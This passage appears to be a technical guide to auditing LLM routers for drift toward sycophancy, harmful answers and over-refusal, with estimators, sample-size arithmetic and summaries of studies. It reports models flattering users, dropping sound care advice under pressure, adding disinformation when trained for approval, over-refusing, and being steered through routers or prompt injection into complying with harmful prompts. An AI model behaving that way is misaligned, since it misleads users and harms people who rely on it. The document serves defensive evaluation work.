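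### How developers might respond

The analysis so far assumes that models stay fixed while traffic moves between them. But developers earn money from traffic, so if routers send more of it to pleasing models, developers have a reason to make their models more pleasing. The router would then indirectly cause a within-model effect. This would also increase the maximum possible drift, because the worst model on each query determines that maximum.

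In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when models are trained to win over an audience. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another model played 20 audience members with different personalities, who compared two messages at a time. They then trained each writing model on the messages most of the audience preferred. They told the models to stay truthful throughout.

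The trained models won more often, and in nine out of ten comparisons they produced more harmful content. With one training method, Qwen's social media posts beat those of the untrained version 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. In the same task, Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, so competing for an audience does not always make a model less honest. Most of the other increases were modest. For example, the share of Llama's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%.

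The gains carried over to real people in the one case El and Zou checked, where participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches 56.2% of the time. But the experiment involved no router, and it measured deception and inflammatory language rather than sycophancy. It shows that training for approval can worsen a model, but it didn't test whether developers would accept the result.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's survey of the market, all 102 models tested gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But the models had not become more sycophantic since 2024, even though developers could have made them so. One possible explanation is that models are already about as agreeable as users like, in which case a router trained on satisfaction would add little pressure toward sycophancy.

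Routers have had little time to affect that trend, since Arena's Max and Cursor's router were both less than a year old in September 2026, the latest month the survey covers. The pressure should also depend on who owns the models in the pool. ChatGPT's router chose only among OpenAI's own models, so no developer could gain traffic from a rival by pleasing users more. In Cursor's pool, models from several developers compete for the same queries, and a developer loses revenue when its model loses traffic.

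## Detect drift in a running router

An operator can forecast drift from the models' sycophancy rates and rewards, but needs data from the running service to check the forecast. If sycophancy rises from 15.0% to 17.6% of answers over three months, the router may have moved traffic to more sycophantic models, a provider may have changed a model, or users may be asking different things. Ordinary logs often lack the details needed to tell these causes apart, so the operator has to plan the comparison before the router goes live.

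### What to log

For each query, the log should record the model's full input, the query type, the model that answered and its exact version, the probability with which the router chose that model, the router's version, and any feedback and when it arrived.

Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe how such logs go wrong. They built a Microsoft service that learned which stories to put on MSN's homepage and, like a router, got feedback only on its own choices. When editors lock a story in place, as MSN's sometimes did, typical systems record the editors' choice with the probability of the algorithm's choice. A router's log has the same fault if the chosen model is down and a backup answers, so it should record both the router's choice and the model that replied.

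The log also needs a fixed waiting period for feedback. On MSN, the service waited ten minutes after each choice before learning from it, because stories that draw quick clicks would otherwise have looked better than they were. A router that learns from feedback as soon as it arrives would similarly favour models whose answers please users immediately.

The exact model version can be hard to obtain. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that all nine model providers they examined offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a central list of which version each general name points to. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. An operator should therefore call a dated version wherever it can. None of the nine providers discloses in its responses how it routed a request, so an operator can't tell from them whether the provider runs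 its own router behind a single model name.

### Start with the traffic shares

The easiest diagnostic is to chart the share of each kind of query that goes to each model. *RouteJudge* (Lai, Hu and Ye, 2026) describes a public platform on which 19 routers choose among 17 models. The two models picked by the most routers each answer the query, and the user votes without knowing which model wrote which answer. The platform's model-selection chart has one bar per router, divided by model. Some routers sent most queries to a few models, while others used much of the pool.

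RouteJudge also computes each bar's entropy, which is highest when a router uses all models equally. If a router with two models goes from a 50/50 split to 30/70, its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.88. A 70/30 split has the same entropy, so the number doesn't show whether traffic moved toward the franker model or away from it, and an auditor needs the chart as well.

For each query, RouteJudge stores every router's choice, including the choices of routers whose model did not answer. An operator can similarly keep a frozen copy of its own old router, run it on today's queries without calling any model, and count how often its choices differ from the current router's. Both routers get the same queries, so a change in what users ask can't by itself make their choices differ.

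*RADE* (2026) proposes a similar statistic for whole AI systems: the probability that two consecutive versions produce different types of outcome for the same request, such as an answer and a refusal. It warns that the statistic misses changes in an answer's content. Comparing routers has a similar limitation, because two versions can choose the same model even though that model has become more sycophantic.

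RouteJudge can't show whether routers drift toward flattery, because it records preferences and doesn't measure sycophancy. It also had only 109 votes from 261 matches by June 8, 2026. Even if a router had appeared in all 109 votes and won half of them, its win rate would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way.

### Why some choices must be random

Traffic shares show where queries went, but not what would have happened if they had gone to another model. If a router sends every relationship question to model B, its logs contain no answers to those questions from model A, and collecting more logs will not add any. Routers often send queries this way. For example, the one built by Wei and colleagues picks models partly at random during training, but once deployed it always picks the model it rates most likely to be best.

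The operator can recover part of the comparison by sending stored questions to A and grading the answers. But no user reads those answers, so the operator won't know whether users would have approved, tried again or left.

Stored records are even less useful for agents. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) swapped a coding agent's model partway through a task and compared its next steps with the log of the original run. After an early swap, only 3% to 8% of the remaining logged steps still described the agent's situation. Predictions from the logs were wrong in all five cases where either the predicted or the actual outcome was success. This was a pilot with two small models that solved few tasks, but the difficulty applies to any agent whose actions change what it sees next. For agents, the operator should assign whole tasks to models at random and let each task run to the end.

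#### The inverse-probability estimate

When a router chooses models partly at random and logs the probabilities, the operator can estimate how a different router would have performed. Suppose a service gets 1,000 spreadsheet questions and 1,000 relationship questions. The router sends each spreadsheet question to model A with probability 0.9 and each relationship question to model B with probability 0.9. Both models flatter on 5% of spreadsheet questions and 25% of relationship questions. In the raw logs, A will flatter on about 7% of its queries and B on about 23%, although the two models behave identically.

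The inverse-probability estimate corrects this by giving more weight to answers that the router was unlikely to collect:

estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ (r / p, if the new router would choose the logged model; otherwise 0)

Here N is the number of logged queries, r is 1 for a sycophantic answer and 0 otherwise, and p is the logged probability that the router would choose the model that answered. To estimate the sycophancy rate if every query went to A, the operator weights each of A's 45 sycophantic spreadsheet answers by 1/0.9 and each of its 25 sycophantic relationship answers by 10. The weighted total is 300, which is 15% of the 2,000 queries. The same calculation for B also gives 15%.

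The formula gives no estimate for a router that never chooses at random, because p is zero for every model it passes over. When p is small, the estimate is unstable. If the router gave A only 1% of 1,000 relationship questions, A would answer about ten, and one more flattering answer among them would raise the estimate by about 10 percentage points. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) note in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that the problem is worst when the new policy often makes choices that the old one seldom made. An operator would face this problem when testing a return to a model that has lost its traffic.

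#### The doubly robust repair

The doubly robust estimate, which Tsiourvas and colleagues use to train routers, starts from a prediction and uses the random choices only to correct it:

estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ [prediction for the new choice + (r − prediction) / p, if the new choice matches the log]

When the new choice differs from the logged one, the estimate uses only the prediction. The prediction should come from a model fitted on separate data. If the operator has logged the true probabilities, a poor prediction makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

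The repair reduces variance more for common outcomes than for rare ones. Suppose the router chose A with probability 0.05 and the operator predicts A's average for every query. The repair then cuts the variance by about two-thirds for a thumbs-up rate of 70%, but by only about a tenth for a sycophancy rate of 10%, because most sycophancy outcomes are zero and add little noise. To reduce the variance further for sycophancy, the operator needs either more random traffic or predictions that are higher for the queries more likely to draw flattery.

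### Keep comparison traffic

Comparison traffic is the small share of queries that the operator assigns to models by chance. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) gives a simple recipe. With a random share ε and K models, each model's probability is:

p = (1 − ε) × the router's own probability + ε/K

If ε is 5% and the pool has five models, a router that otherwise always picks its top-ranked model will pick that model 96% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The log must contain these final probabilities because the correction divides by the probabilities that produced the data. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* also assumes a minimum probability for every model and suggests mixing in uniform random traffic to guarantee it.

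The operator should assign whole conversations rather than single messages, because one model's reply affects the user's next question. It may also want to keep weak models away from dangerous requests, but then it can't use the comparison traffic to evaluate how those models handle them.

Online routers may not keep enough random traffic to detect drift. In *Learning to Route and Schedule LLMs from User Retrials*, Bae, Son and Lee (2026) make the chance of a random choice inversely proportional to the square root of the round number. With the constant in their schedule set to 1, the chance is about 1% at the 10,000th round and 0.1% at the millionth. The second million rounds would add at most about 830 random choices across the whole pool. That suits a router that has nearly finished learning, but drift can build up over the same period, so an operator watching for drift should keep the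 chance constant. The MSN service randomised a third of its choices, though a poor answer from a model probably harms a user more than a dull headline does.

#### What feedback is available

Bae and colleagues chose retries as their signal because few users give ratings. The router counts an answer as a failure if the user sends the query again, and as a success otherwise. They identified retries in public chat logs by looking for repeated or very similar queries from the same user. The signal requires no effort from users but, like Cursor's, it misses false answers that users believe. It also counts users as satisfied when they give up and leave.

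Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, assume that users provide no ratings. Their router can get a limited number of ratings from people or a stronger model, and it requests them for the past queries from which it would learn most. An auditor can also have only a limited number of answers graded, but should choose most of them at random, because the queries most useful for training the router are not typical of its traffic.

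### Rerun fixed probes and grade blind

Comparison traffic reflects real use but accumulates slowly, so the operator should also keep a set of probe queries. It should send them to every model at regular intervals, such as weekly, and whenever a version changes. It should also run them through the router, without letting the router learn from the results.

*RADE* recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of probes and a fresh one. The permanent set makes results comparable over time, and the fresh set guards against providers tuning their models to a known test, a risk that Abraham and Bucknall also raise. The operator should send each probe several times because a model's response can change between runs. In Gonuguntla's control runs, one small model departed from its own earlier actions more than 90% of the time, even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

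The operator should hide the model's name, the router's version and the date from the grader, and shuffle old and new answers together. Otherwise, a grader who expects the new router to flatter users may find more flattery in its answers.

### Split the change

With each model's traffic share w and sycophancy rate s before and after, the auditor can divide the change into two parts:

mix effect = Σ (new w − old w) × old s

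within-model effect = Σ new w × (new s − old s)

Here is the calculation for the rise from 15.0% to 17.6%:

| | Model A | Model B | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 50% → 30% | 50% → 70% | |
| Sycophancy | 10% → 12% | 20% → 20% | 15.0% → 17.6% |
| Mix effect | −2.0 points | +4.0 points | +2.0 points |
| Within-model effect | +0.6 points | 0 | +0.6 points |

Most of the rise came from traffic moving to B. Testing the models separately would have shown only A's 2-point increase.

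The split depends partly on which sycophancy rates and traffic shares the auditor uses. With the new rates for the mix effect and the old shares for the within-model effect, the same data give a mix effect of 1.6 points and a within-model effect of 1.0. The results differ because A became more sycophantic while losing traffic. Either version is acceptable, but the auditor should choose one in advance and keep to it.

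A mix effect also doesn't prove that the router learned to select for flattery, so the auditor should check its timing against the logged router versions and the dates of company decisions.

The auditor should do the calculation separately for each kind of query, because changes in what users ask can produce the same total. Suppose the system gives sycophantic answers to 30% of personal questions and 10% of all others. If personal questions grow from 25% to 38% of traffic, the overall sycophancy rate rises from 15.0% to 17.6% even though neither the router nor any model has changed.

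### How many answers to grade

For two independent samples of equal size, the usual approximation for the number of answers to grade in each period is:

n ≈ 7.85 × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₂ − s₁)²

The constant 7.85 gives the test 80% power at the 5% significance level, so it will detect a real rise of the stated size four times out of five and report a change where there is none one time in twenty. For a rise from 15.0% to 17.6%, n is about 3,200. For a rise half as large, n would be about 12,300.

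These figures assume independent answers. If the auditor grades four answers from each conversation and their correlation is 0.2, the required number of graded answers grows by 60%, to about 5,100. Grading one answer from each of many conversations is more efficient.

Measuring the parts of the split takes more data than measuring the total. To detect A's rise from 10% to 12%, the auditor needs about 3,800 of A's answers in each period. If A receives only 1% of traffic, collecting that many takes about 380,000 queries. Probes are quicker because the auditor can compare two answers to the same question. If the answers to 3% of probes change from acceptable to sycophantic and 1% change the other way, about 780 probes are enough to detect the shift. But the result applies only to the probes, which may not resemble the service's traffic.

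To track refusals, the auditor should sample harmful and harmless requests separately, because a drop in refusals in a random sample of all traffic might only mean that fewer people asked for something dangerous. In a sample of harmful requests, detecting a fall in justified refusals from 90% to 85% takes about 680 requests per period.

### What else can look like drift

| Cause | What changes | What stays the same |
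|---|---|---|
| The router moves traffic | Model shares when the old and new routers run on the same queries | Each model's sycophancy on the probes |
| A provider changes a model | That model's results on the probes, often from a particular date | The router's choices on the probes, until it learns from new feedback |
| The grader changes | Results for several models at once, including stored answers graded again | Model shares and user feedback |
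| Users ask different things | The share of each kind of query, or its wording and length | Router choices and model results on the probes |
| Dissatisfied users leave | Average approval, and how many of the original users remain | Approval among those who stay |

#### Grader error

A grader with constant error rates usually makes real drift harder to detect rather than creating false drift. Suppose it wrongly flags one acceptable answer in seven, as the grader used by Bhattacharjee and colleagues did, and misses no sycophantic ones. A rise in the true sycophancy rate from 15.0% to 17.6% will then appear as a rise from 27.1% to 29.4%, and the auditor will need about 6,400 answers per period instead of 3,200 to detect it.

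A change in the grader can look like drift in the router. A 3-point increase in the grader's false-alarm rate would raise the measured rate by about 2.5 points, nearly the whole rise in the example. The auditor can catch this by having the current grader regrade a sample of old answers.

Collecting more scores from a biased judge makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias, as Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes calibrating cheap scores against a smaller set of expensive, trusted labels. To track drift, an auditor should collect some trusted labels in every period and for every model, since the judge's bias may vary across periods and models.

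#### Silent model updates

Providers can change a hosted model without changing its name or address. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that such changes can make a model refuse requests it used to accept. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), alarms based on error rates will not detect these changes, which can take from a day to several weeks to discover.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a way to detect model changes early and cheaply. Every hour, they sent each model the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave to possible first words or word fragments. Over just more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 of 189 endpoints, the addresses through which customers reach a model. Hourly checks of one endpoint would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The method works only on endpoints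 that return these probabilities, as 23% of the reachable endpoints on one large marketplace did. It also doesn't show whether a model became more sycophantic or merely moved to different hardware, so the operator should treat an alert as a reason to rerun the probes.

#### Users who leave or ask differently

A model's sycophancy rate can rise because it receives different queries. If the router starts sending model A more relationship questions, A's sycophancy in the logs may rise from 10% to 12% without any change in the model. An auditor who looked only at the logs would mistake this routing effect for a within-model effect, but flat results on the probes would show that A hadn't changed. Longer prompts can have a similar effect, since *Evaluation Blindness* lists them as a cause of declining output quality.

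When users leave, approval rates are distorted more than graded sycophancy is. Suppose 600 users who enjoy flattery approve of 80% of answers, while 400 who dislike it approve of 40%. Average approval is 64%. If half the second group leaves, the average rises to 70%, although neither group's approval rate has changed. The operator can detect this by following the original users, and by keeping some users on the old router for months to see whether fewer of them leave.

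Ratings have a similar problem even when nobody leaves. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) estimates how likely a user is to rate each turn and gives more weight to ratings from turns that users seldom rate. Its predictor ranked a rated turn above an unrated one about 71% of the time, so the missing ratings were not random. This weighting can't account for differences the log doesn't capture, such as annoyance a user never expressed.

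#### Satisfaction and sycophancy rising together

When satisfaction and sycophancy both rise, the router may have improved in some ways, but satisfaction alone won't reveal the added sycophancy. Suppose users approve of 80% of sycophantic answers and 70% of the others. A 2.6-point rise in the share of sycophantic answers would then add only 0.26 points to approval. If approval rose by 3 points, most of the gain must have another cause, such as more accurate answers or shorter waits.

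To investigate, the operator can randomly assign some conversations to the frozen old router and others to the current one, then compare approval, correctness and sycophancy for each kind of query. If approval and correctness rise on coding questions while sycophancy stays flat, the current router has probably improved on those questions. If approval and sycophancy rise on relationship questions while the quality of the advice does not, the operator should stop the router from learning on those questions until the operator has examined them.

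## Measure risk on each route

An operator can't determine how often the routed system fails on harmful queries by testing each model in the pool separately, because the failure rate also depends on which of those queries the router sends to each model.

Suppose a cheap model gives harmful answers to 20% of harmful queries and a strong model to 2%, and the router sends 80% of all traffic to the cheap one. Weighting the two rates by traffic gives an estimated failure rate of 16.4% on harmful queries (0.80 × 20% + 0.20 × 2%). But harmful queries are a small part of traffic, so the router could send nearly all of them to one model without visibly changing the 80/20 split. The true failure rate is 19.1% if 95% of harmful queries go to the cheap model, and 3.8% if only 10% do.

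In general:

system failure rate = Σ (route's share of harmful queries × failure rate on that route)

The router affects both factors. The 19.1% figure assumes that the cheap model fails on 20% of the harmful queries it receives. If the router sends the blatant ones to the strong model, the cheap model gets the subtler ones and may fail on more than 20%. The system can even fail more often than any model in the pool would alone, as in the earlier example with moral and factual queries.

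### Where routers send harmful queries

In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) ran 50 harmful prompts through several routers that each chose between a strong and a weak model. Three open-source routers, which Ong and colleagues had trained on Arena votes and GPT-4's judgments, sent 4%, 8% and 48% of the prompts to the strong model, GPT-4o, and the rest to the weak one, Mistral-7B. One commercial router from Amazon sent 10% to the stronger of two Claude models, and another sent 69% to the stronger of two Llama models.

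Mistral complied with every harmful prompt. GPT-4o complied with none, except under the researchers' most effective attack, which worked 60% of the time. The router that sent 4% of prompts to GPT-4o would therefore have given harmful answers to about 96% of the harmful prompts sent without an attack.

The routers seemed to react to a query's topic more than its difficulty. They sent nearly all maths and coding questions to the strong model, including ones that the weak model could answer just as well. Kassem and colleagues suspect that an imbalance in the training data caused this. The votes may also have contributed, because Arena voters tend to vote against refusals, so training on their votes would do little to make a router prefer a strong model that refuses.

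A single cost adjustment can move a whole topic to a different model. On one benchmark, raising the router's threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the share of maths questions sent to the strong model from 100% to 0%. An operator who changes a threshold or λ to save money should measure again which model the harmful queries go to.

The models in this study are old, and a current cheap model would probably refuse far more than Mistral-7B did. The percentages are also rough because the study used only 50 harmful prompts. Still, they justify running the same test on a current router, which takes little compute because the router can choose a model for each prompt without any model answering it. Crafted queries can also influence which model a router chooses, so attackers may reach a different mix of models than ordinary users do.

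### Define the routes and test what they receive

The auditor should sort queries into kinds before looking at any results, using features that are likely to change the risk. Topic is the obvious one, but the user's attitude can matter more. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) examined conversations in which people asked for advice about someone in their care. It took cases in which a model had first given appropriate advice and counted how often the model had abandoned that advice by the fifth turn. After neutral follow-up questions, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 3.9% of cases and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna in 4.2%. When the caregiver said he preferred a worse option, the rates rose by 30.0 percentage points for Sol and 28.5 for Luna.

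The two models differed by a point or two, while the caregiver's stated preference changed the result by about 30 points, so sending these queries to the more expensive model would not have made the answers safer. An auditor who put all health questions into one route would get an average that described neither the neutral users nor the insistent ones.

The auditor draws a random sample of logged queries from each route and grades the answers, then sends the same queries to the other models in the pool and grades those answers too. If a route fails on 12% of its queries and another model fails on 11% of them, moving the queries to that model will hardly help. If the other model fails on only 3%, the router's choice of model accounts for most of the risk.

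Logs often contain too few harmful queries for this, so the auditor also needs a set of written test prompts. The auditor should first run these prompts through a frozen copy of the router to find out which model would receive each one. Results for written prompts should be reported separately from those for logged queries, since real users may phrase harmful requests differently.

#### Run the whole system

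The last test sends queries through the complete service, with its instructions, memory, filters and backup models in place. If the formula predicts a failure rate of 19.1% and the complete service fails on 25%, something the component tests didn't cover is adding risk. For example, the strong model might be timing out, and a backup model might be answering its queries.

Running the whole system matters most for agents, because their outcomes depend on every step. Gonuguntla found that switching models partway through coding tasks changed the outcome in five runs, while letting the original model continue from the same point changed it in none of 359.

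An agent can also meet danger after the router has chosen a model. Bhatti and Vaddina studied records from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents come across hostile instructions while they work. They estimate that even a perfect router that chose a model before each task would lower harm by at most two percentage points, partly because the safest models in the benchmark rarely failed, which left little room for improvement. But a router that reads only the user's request also has no access to a web page that the agent will open ten steps later, so an auditor cannot judge an agent's route from the opening request alone.

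### Report harm, sycophancy and over-refusal together

Each of the three rates needs its own denominator. The auditor should divide harmful answers by harmful queries, refusals of harmless requests by harmless queries, and sycophantic answers by queries in which the user gave the model something to agree with. Reporting the number of bad answers per 10,000 queries of all kinds also helps, because a high failure rate on rare queries may affect few people.

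If harm were the only measure, a router would score well by sending everything to the most cautious model. Bhatti and Vaddina compared 44 models, and the least harmful one ranked 37th on over-refusal, refusing harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. In a combined score, a fall in over-refusal could hide a rise in harmful answers.

These rankings can change depending on which judge grades the answers. Two published AI judges graded the same answers from all 44 models, and each ranked a different model as the safest. Their top fives had three models in common on harm and only one on over-refusal. An auditor comparing routes should therefore use the same judge for all of them and name it.

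#### Weight by severity

Traffic alone is a poor guide to which route needs attention first. In this invented example, the operator has assigned each kind of failure a severity weight:

| Route | Queries per 10,000 | Bad answers | Severity weight | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet help, cheap model | 7,900 | 237 (3%) | 1 | 237 |
| Relationship advice, cheap model | 2,000 | 300 (15%) | 3 | 900 |
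| Medication doses, strong model | 100 | 10 (10%) | 100 | 1,000 |

Medication questions produce under 2% of the bad answers but 47% of the weighted harm. The 47% figure depends heavily on the weights, which are a matter of judgment. With a weight of 20 instead of 100, medication would account for 15% of the weighted harm, and relationship advice would rank first. The operator should set the weights before seeing the failure rates, publish the weights, and check whether a reasonable change to them would change how the routes rank.

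### Rare routes

A route can pass every test and still be fairly risky. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row (0.99³⁰⁰). So 300 clean tests rule out failure rates above about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level, but they don't rule out lower rates. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives this upper limit approximately. To rule out a failure rate above 0.1%, which an operator might want for medication doses, the auditor needs about 3,000 clean tests. A single failure in 300 tests raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

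An auditor who samples traffic at random would have to grade about 30,000 answers to get 300 from a route with 1% of traffic. Using the route labels in the log to draw 300 queries from each route takes much less grading. With 20 routes, the auditor grades 6,000 answers and can still calculate an overall rate by weighting each route's result by its share of traffic.

Sampling by route reduces the number of answers auditors have to grade, but they still have to wait for enough queries on rare routes. If a service handles 1,000 queries a day and sends 1% of them to a route, collecting 300 queries on that route takes a month. If only 1% of the route's queries are harmful, collecting 300 harmful ones takes about three million queries across the service, or more than eight years. Auditors will therefore depend largely on prompts written for testing to measure harm on rare routes. Asking each of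 30 prompts ten times isn't equivalent to running 300 independent tests, because answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

Testing many routes also creates more chances for error. If each of 20 upper limits has a 5% chance of being too low, on average one will be too low. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) compares many models and routers at once and handles the same problem by dividing the 5% among all the comparisons. With 20 routes, each limit then has a 0.25% chance of being too low. After 300 tests with no failures, the upper limit on a route's failure rate is now about 2%, and the auditor needs about 600 such tests to bring it back down to 1%.

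All these limits assume that the grader catches every failure. If it misses one in five, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 tests in which it found no failures rises from 1% to about 1.25%. The auditor should have people check some of the answers that the grader passed, especially on routes where it found no failures.

### Conversations that change model midway

Single-message tests can miss much of the risk, because unsafe replies often come after the first turn. Xue and colleagues report that 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one turn. Some routers choose a model at each turn. *TAF-MED* (2026) ran 4,000 three-turn conversations with simulated users who said they meant to treat themselves. Models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies, and 71.6% of the conversations contained at least one unsafe reply.

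A model's first reply also did not reliably predict whether its later replies would be safe. Among conversations that began safely, Gemini 2.5 Pro went on to give unsafe guidance in 96.2%, while Grok 4.3 did so in only 24.4%. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) similarly found that conversations ended up about equally harmful whether the model had refused at first or partly complied. In its statistical model, a safer first reply still predicted a safer conversation, so first-turn tests have some value. But the auditor should grade whole conversations and fail any that contains an unsafe reply.

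#### What the next model inherits

When the router switches models, the new model has to continue a conversation that another model wrote. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by having one model write the early replies and another write the last one. The study covered all 72 ordered pairs of nine models, using 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. On a test of following instructions that accumulate over three turns, switching changed the last model's success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points, compared with conversations it wrote alone. The change was statistically significant for 18 of the 72 pairs, whereas chance alone would produce three or four.

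The direction of the switch affected performance. Weak models often did better after a strong model's replies, perhaps because those replies gave them a good pattern to follow. On the other benchmark, which asks questions about a passage, models sometimes stuck to an earlier answer in the conversation even though they could still check the passage.

Something similar could happen with sycophancy. Suppose a flattering model tells the marketing manager that her incorrect conversion rate is right, and the router then moves her to a franker model. That model might have caught the error in a new conversation, but after the switch it may treat the figure as settled. This is an inference, because Khraishi and colleagues measured instruction following and accuracy, not sycophancy. Bhatti and Vaddina searched for a study that switched models partway through an attack and found none.

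Moving a conversation to a stronger model may therefore provide less protection than that model's own scores suggest. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested such switches on 500 coding tasks with two pairs of models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol. The table shows the share of tasks solved when the stronger model took over from the cheaper one.

| | Claude pair | GPT pair |
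|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 60.7% | 58.7% |
| Strong model takes over, with the full history | 69.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong model takes over, with the edited files but no history | 72.4% | 79.7% |
| Strong model alone | 79.2% | 83.7% |

When the strong model took over with the full history, it recovered less than half of the quality gap. Removing the cheap model's history helped, especially for the GPT pair. When the cheap model took over instead, removing the strong model's history made it do worse. These results concern quality, not harm, but an operator who plans to move risky conversations to a safer model should test that model on the kind of conversations it will take over, both with and without the earlier replies.

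#### How to test a switch

If the log records which model wrote each reply, the auditor can treat each ordered pair of models as a separate route and grade the first reply after a switch from the first model to the second. Before adding a model to the pool, the operator can send it the opening turns of stored conversations and grade its next reply. This fairly tests only that reply, because a real user would respond differently to a different answer. To test the rest of the conversation, the operator can use a simulated user that responds to each reply, as Xue and colleagues do.

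Even a pool of nine models has 72 ordered pairs, most of which will be rare. Khraishi and colleagues could explain about 70% of the variation among pairs by giving each model two numbers: how much its replies help or hurt whichever model comes next, and how much it gains or loses when it follows another model. That reduces 72 estimates to 18. The second number hardly carried over between the two benchmarks, so an operator would have to estimate it on its own kinds of conversation. The auditor can then directly test the pairs that the estimates fit badly.

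### Choose the single-model baseline in advance

To tell whether routing made things worse, the auditor needs to compare a route's failure rate with a single-model baseline, which is the result of sending every query to one fixed model. The choice of that model can determine whether routing looks better or worse.

Many evaluations use hindsight to choose the single model that routers are compared with. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routing methods on data from 33 models and compared each method with the model that had the highest average accuracy on the test itself. Several routers, including a commercial one, failed to beat that model. But operators have to choose a model before they can see its future results.

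Choosing the best model after seeing the test results makes the baseline look safer than it is, even when the models are equally good. Suppose two models both fail on 10% of harmful queries, and the auditor tests each on 100. One will usually do better by chance, and the lower measured failure rate will average about 8.3%. With 44 such models, the lowest will average about 4%, though whichever model the operator picks will still fail on 10% of harmful queries.

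Shihab and colleagues avoid this by splitting the data. They choose the baseline and train the routers on one half of the questions, then use the other half once, for the final test. They used this method to measure the accuracy of routing among eight small models. A perfect router would have beaten the best fixed model by 9.7 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, and the best practical router achieved only 7.5 to 14.4% of that gain. After allowing for the number of routers they had tried, they could not rule out that routing gained nothing. An operator who tries several routers and reports the best one needs to make the same allowance.

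#### How much hindsight is worth

Bhatti and Vaddina measured the effect of hindsight on harm. They used 44 models' answers to 393 harmful requests in seven categories, all from HELM Safety, a public collection of test results. They counted an answer as harmful if either of two AI judges rated it harmful. Their router used a request's text to predict how likely each model was to give a harmful answer, then chose the model with the lowest predicted risk. They used only the training data to adjust how strongly the router responded to individual requests.

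They split the requests in two ways. In a random split, requests from every category appear in both the training data and the test data. In a held-out split, whole categories appear only in the test data, so a baseline might be chosen without any copyright requests and then tested on them. The held-out split is closer to the situation of an operator facing a new kind of misuse.

The baseline chosen in advance produced harmful answers more often than the one chosen with hindsight, by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points under random splits and by 4.5 to 11.3 percentage points when categories were held out. The table gives harm rates for the held-out splits.

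| Models in the pool | Baseline chosen with hindsight | Baseline chosen in advance | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router looks harmful at every pool size when compared with the hindsight baseline, but it is slightly safer on average than the baseline chosen in advance. The hindsight baseline can be unrealistic. It reaches 0.0% in the bottom row because it could use a different model for each group of test requests, and at least one of the 44 models gave no harmful answers in each group. When Bhatti and Vaddina instead chose one hindsight model for the whole test, as *LLMRouterBench* does, the difference between the baselines shrank to 0.022–0.084 with held-out categories.

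The router's small lead is weak evidence that routing itself helps. The router usually sent every request to the model that the operator would have picked anyway, so the typical difference between the router and the operator's choice was zero. With two models in the pool, 98.2% of the average gain came from choosing a fixed model by predicted risk instead of by past harm, and almost none came from matching individual requests to models.

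Under random splits, the router did match requests to models, and it beat even the hindsight baseline by 1.5 to 3.6 points. Given one harmful and one harmless answer from the same model, it gave the harmful one a higher risk about 86% of the time, compared with 65% when the categories were new. A router can therefore reduce harm on familiar kinds of request but lose that ability on new ones.

The size of the hindsight effect varies a good deal. With the full pool of 44 models, it was 0.113 when a harmful label from either judge counted, but only 0.012 when one of the judges was used alone. For pools of two models, copyright requests accounted for much of the gap between random and held-out splits. Only three of seven sets of safety tests met the standard that Bhatti and Vaddina had set in advance for a clear effect of held-out categories, and the effect was large only on the HELM requests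 described here. On *LLMRouterBench*'s own data with a full pool of 20 models, hindsight made no difference. An operator can't assume hindsight will distort its comparison by any particular amount, but choosing the baseline in advance takes no extra work.

#### Set up the comparison

The operator should use past data to pick the baseline model, with a rule that covers over-refusal and sycophancy as well as harm. A rule based on harm alone could select a model that refuses too many harmless requests to be useful for all traffic. The operator then keeps that choice fixed and sends the same new queries to the baseline and the routed system. The operator can also report a hindsight baseline for reference, labeled to show how it was chosen.

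The comparison should cover each route as well as the total. A router might beat the baseline overall because it handles spreadsheet questions well, yet do worse than the baseline on questions about medication doses. The operator could then keep the router for spreadsheets and limit which models may answer medication questions.

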